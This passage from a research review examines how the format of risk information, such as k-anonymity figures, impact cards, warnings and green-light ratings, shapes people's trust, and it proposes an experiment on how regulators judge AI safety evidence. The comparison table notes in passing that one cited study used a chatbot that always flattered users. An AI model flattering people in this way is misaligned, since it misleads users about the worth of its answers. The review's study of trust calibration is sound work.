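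These participants were right to see a danger, because a determined employer could investigate 100 people. But they read the scale backwards. On either reading, k = 50 would seem half as risky as k = 100, although it doubles the chance of a correct guess. A third participant read k = 20 as a one-in-20 chance of being identified and imagined the character feeling relieved. One in 20 is the chance that a random guess would be right, but someone who knows the author wouldn't have to guess at random.

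Participants misread the estimate only in formats that contained numbers. A format that showed only "low", "moderate" or "high" avoided these mistakes but left participants unsure why a post was risky. Krsek and colleagues recommend a plain sentence, such as one saying that the details in a post could narrow its author down to 20 people, which is a moderate privacy risk. They did not test that sentence, and a study of 44 people's imagined stories can't show how common each mistake is. But readers could easily make a similar mistake with AI safety scores, such as taking a score of 74 out of 100 to mean that a model is safe 74% of the time.

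### A short card and a full report

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing format on professionals. They recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each participant read a short card about one AI system and a longer report about another, and after each wrote an email for or against using that system. One system recognised shoppers' faces at a supermarket checkout, and the other read number plates in its car park. The card had much the same content as the report, but was less wordy and used tables and a coloured bar for the level of risk.

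Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Quality with report | Quality with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The card helped people find and use information. But the raters gave higher scores to emails that covered topics such as risks and mitigations, which had their own section on the card, so a high score does not show that the writer made the right recommendation. Some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision, and 42% of the compliance experts preferred the report.

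Bogucka and colleagues did not measure trust or vary the quality of the evidence, but they cite an experiment by Bracamonte and others that compared short and long descriptions of an AI model. People found the short description easier to understand but considered the AI slightly less trustworthy after reading it. A clearer format may therefore not be the one that readers trust most.

### Which studies can detect calibrated trust

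| Study | What the researchers varied | Can it detect calibrated trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Presence and content of risk cards | No, everyone saw the same AI answers |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Presence and wording of a warning | No, the chatbot always flattered users |
| Todkar | Presence and placement of a disclaimer | No, the quality of the advice did not vary |
| Dorsch and Deroy | Wording | No, the quality of the AI did not vary |
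| Bogucka and colleagues | Format | No, the quality of the evidence did not vary |
| Tausch and colleagues | Type of assurance, then investment results | Partly, but the right level of trust is unclear |
| Study summarised by OwnYourAI | Certification and the system's reliability | Yes, if trust follows reliability |

Another way to test calibration is to check whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when it expressed high confidence, even when the recommendations were wrong. Low confidence led them to reject correct ones. A display that lowered the stated confidence would have prevented some errors and caused others.

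In a simulated market for AI products, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) varied the share of low-quality systems and how much information sellers had to disclose. They compared people's choices with those of an ideal buyer who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

For example, suppose that 60% of systems are good, and that 90% of good systems and 30% of poor ones carry a certain label. The chance that a labelled system is good is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or 82%. A buyer who feels 95% sure trusts the label too much, while one who stays at 60% has ignored it. Most studies of warnings have no correct figure like this to compare against, so researchers can't tell whether trust fell too far or not far enough.

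### The missing experiment on regulators

No published experiment appears to have given regulators or auditors the same AI safety evidence in different formats. The officers who saw words or percentages were judging military operations, and the survey of the Systemic Risk Index's users had no comparison group.

One control in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) keeps the format of the evidence but pairs it with the wrong case. The paper studies audit reports written with the help of language models, not human auditors, but researchers could run a similar test on officials by giving them a professional-looking appendix that belongs to another model and seeing whether they notice.

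The main experiment would combine each format with both strong and weak evidence. Every participant would read that a fictional AI model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of prompts. In the weak version, the developer wrote 1,000 prompts itself, found 3 harmful answers and never checked its automated grader. In the strong version, an independent evaluator ran 10,000 prompts, found 30 harmful answers and had people check a random sample of the grades.

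The front page would show either a percentage with its interval, a letter grade or a green light. In every case, an appendix would give the full details, including the count and the interval. The invented approval rates below show what distortion might look like.

| Front page | Approve with weak evidence | Approve with strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage with interval | 30% | 60% |
| Green light | 55% | 60% |

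Here the green light reduces the difference in approval rates between strong and weak evidence from 30 percentage points to 5. If the approval rates with a green light were instead 40% for weak evidence and 70% for strong evidence, the light would make officials more trusting in general but no less sensitive to the evidence.

Researchers should record officials' decisions as well as their stated trust, because the two may differ. Officials could approve the claim, reject it, or ask for more evidence and specify what they want. Asking for independent tests would be sensible in the weak version but partly redundant in the strong one. The researchers could also track which pages of the appendix officials open. They should ask separately whether officials believe the claim and whether they could defend accepting it. Staff of the EU's AI Office, which does not approve models before release, could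 instead decide whether to demand access to the model.

Finding enough professionals would be the hardest part. If half of the participants approved the claim in one format, researchers would need about 340 people for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% in another. They would need about four times as many to detect a 15-point difference between formats in how much the evidence affects approval. The AI Office's enforcement unit has only a few dozen staff.

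Each participant could instead judge several fictional models, with the format and the quality of evidence chosen at random for each. Auditors, national regulators and staff of government AI safety institutes could also take part. If members of the public judged the same cases, researchers could see how far the existing experiments on volunteers apply to professionals.
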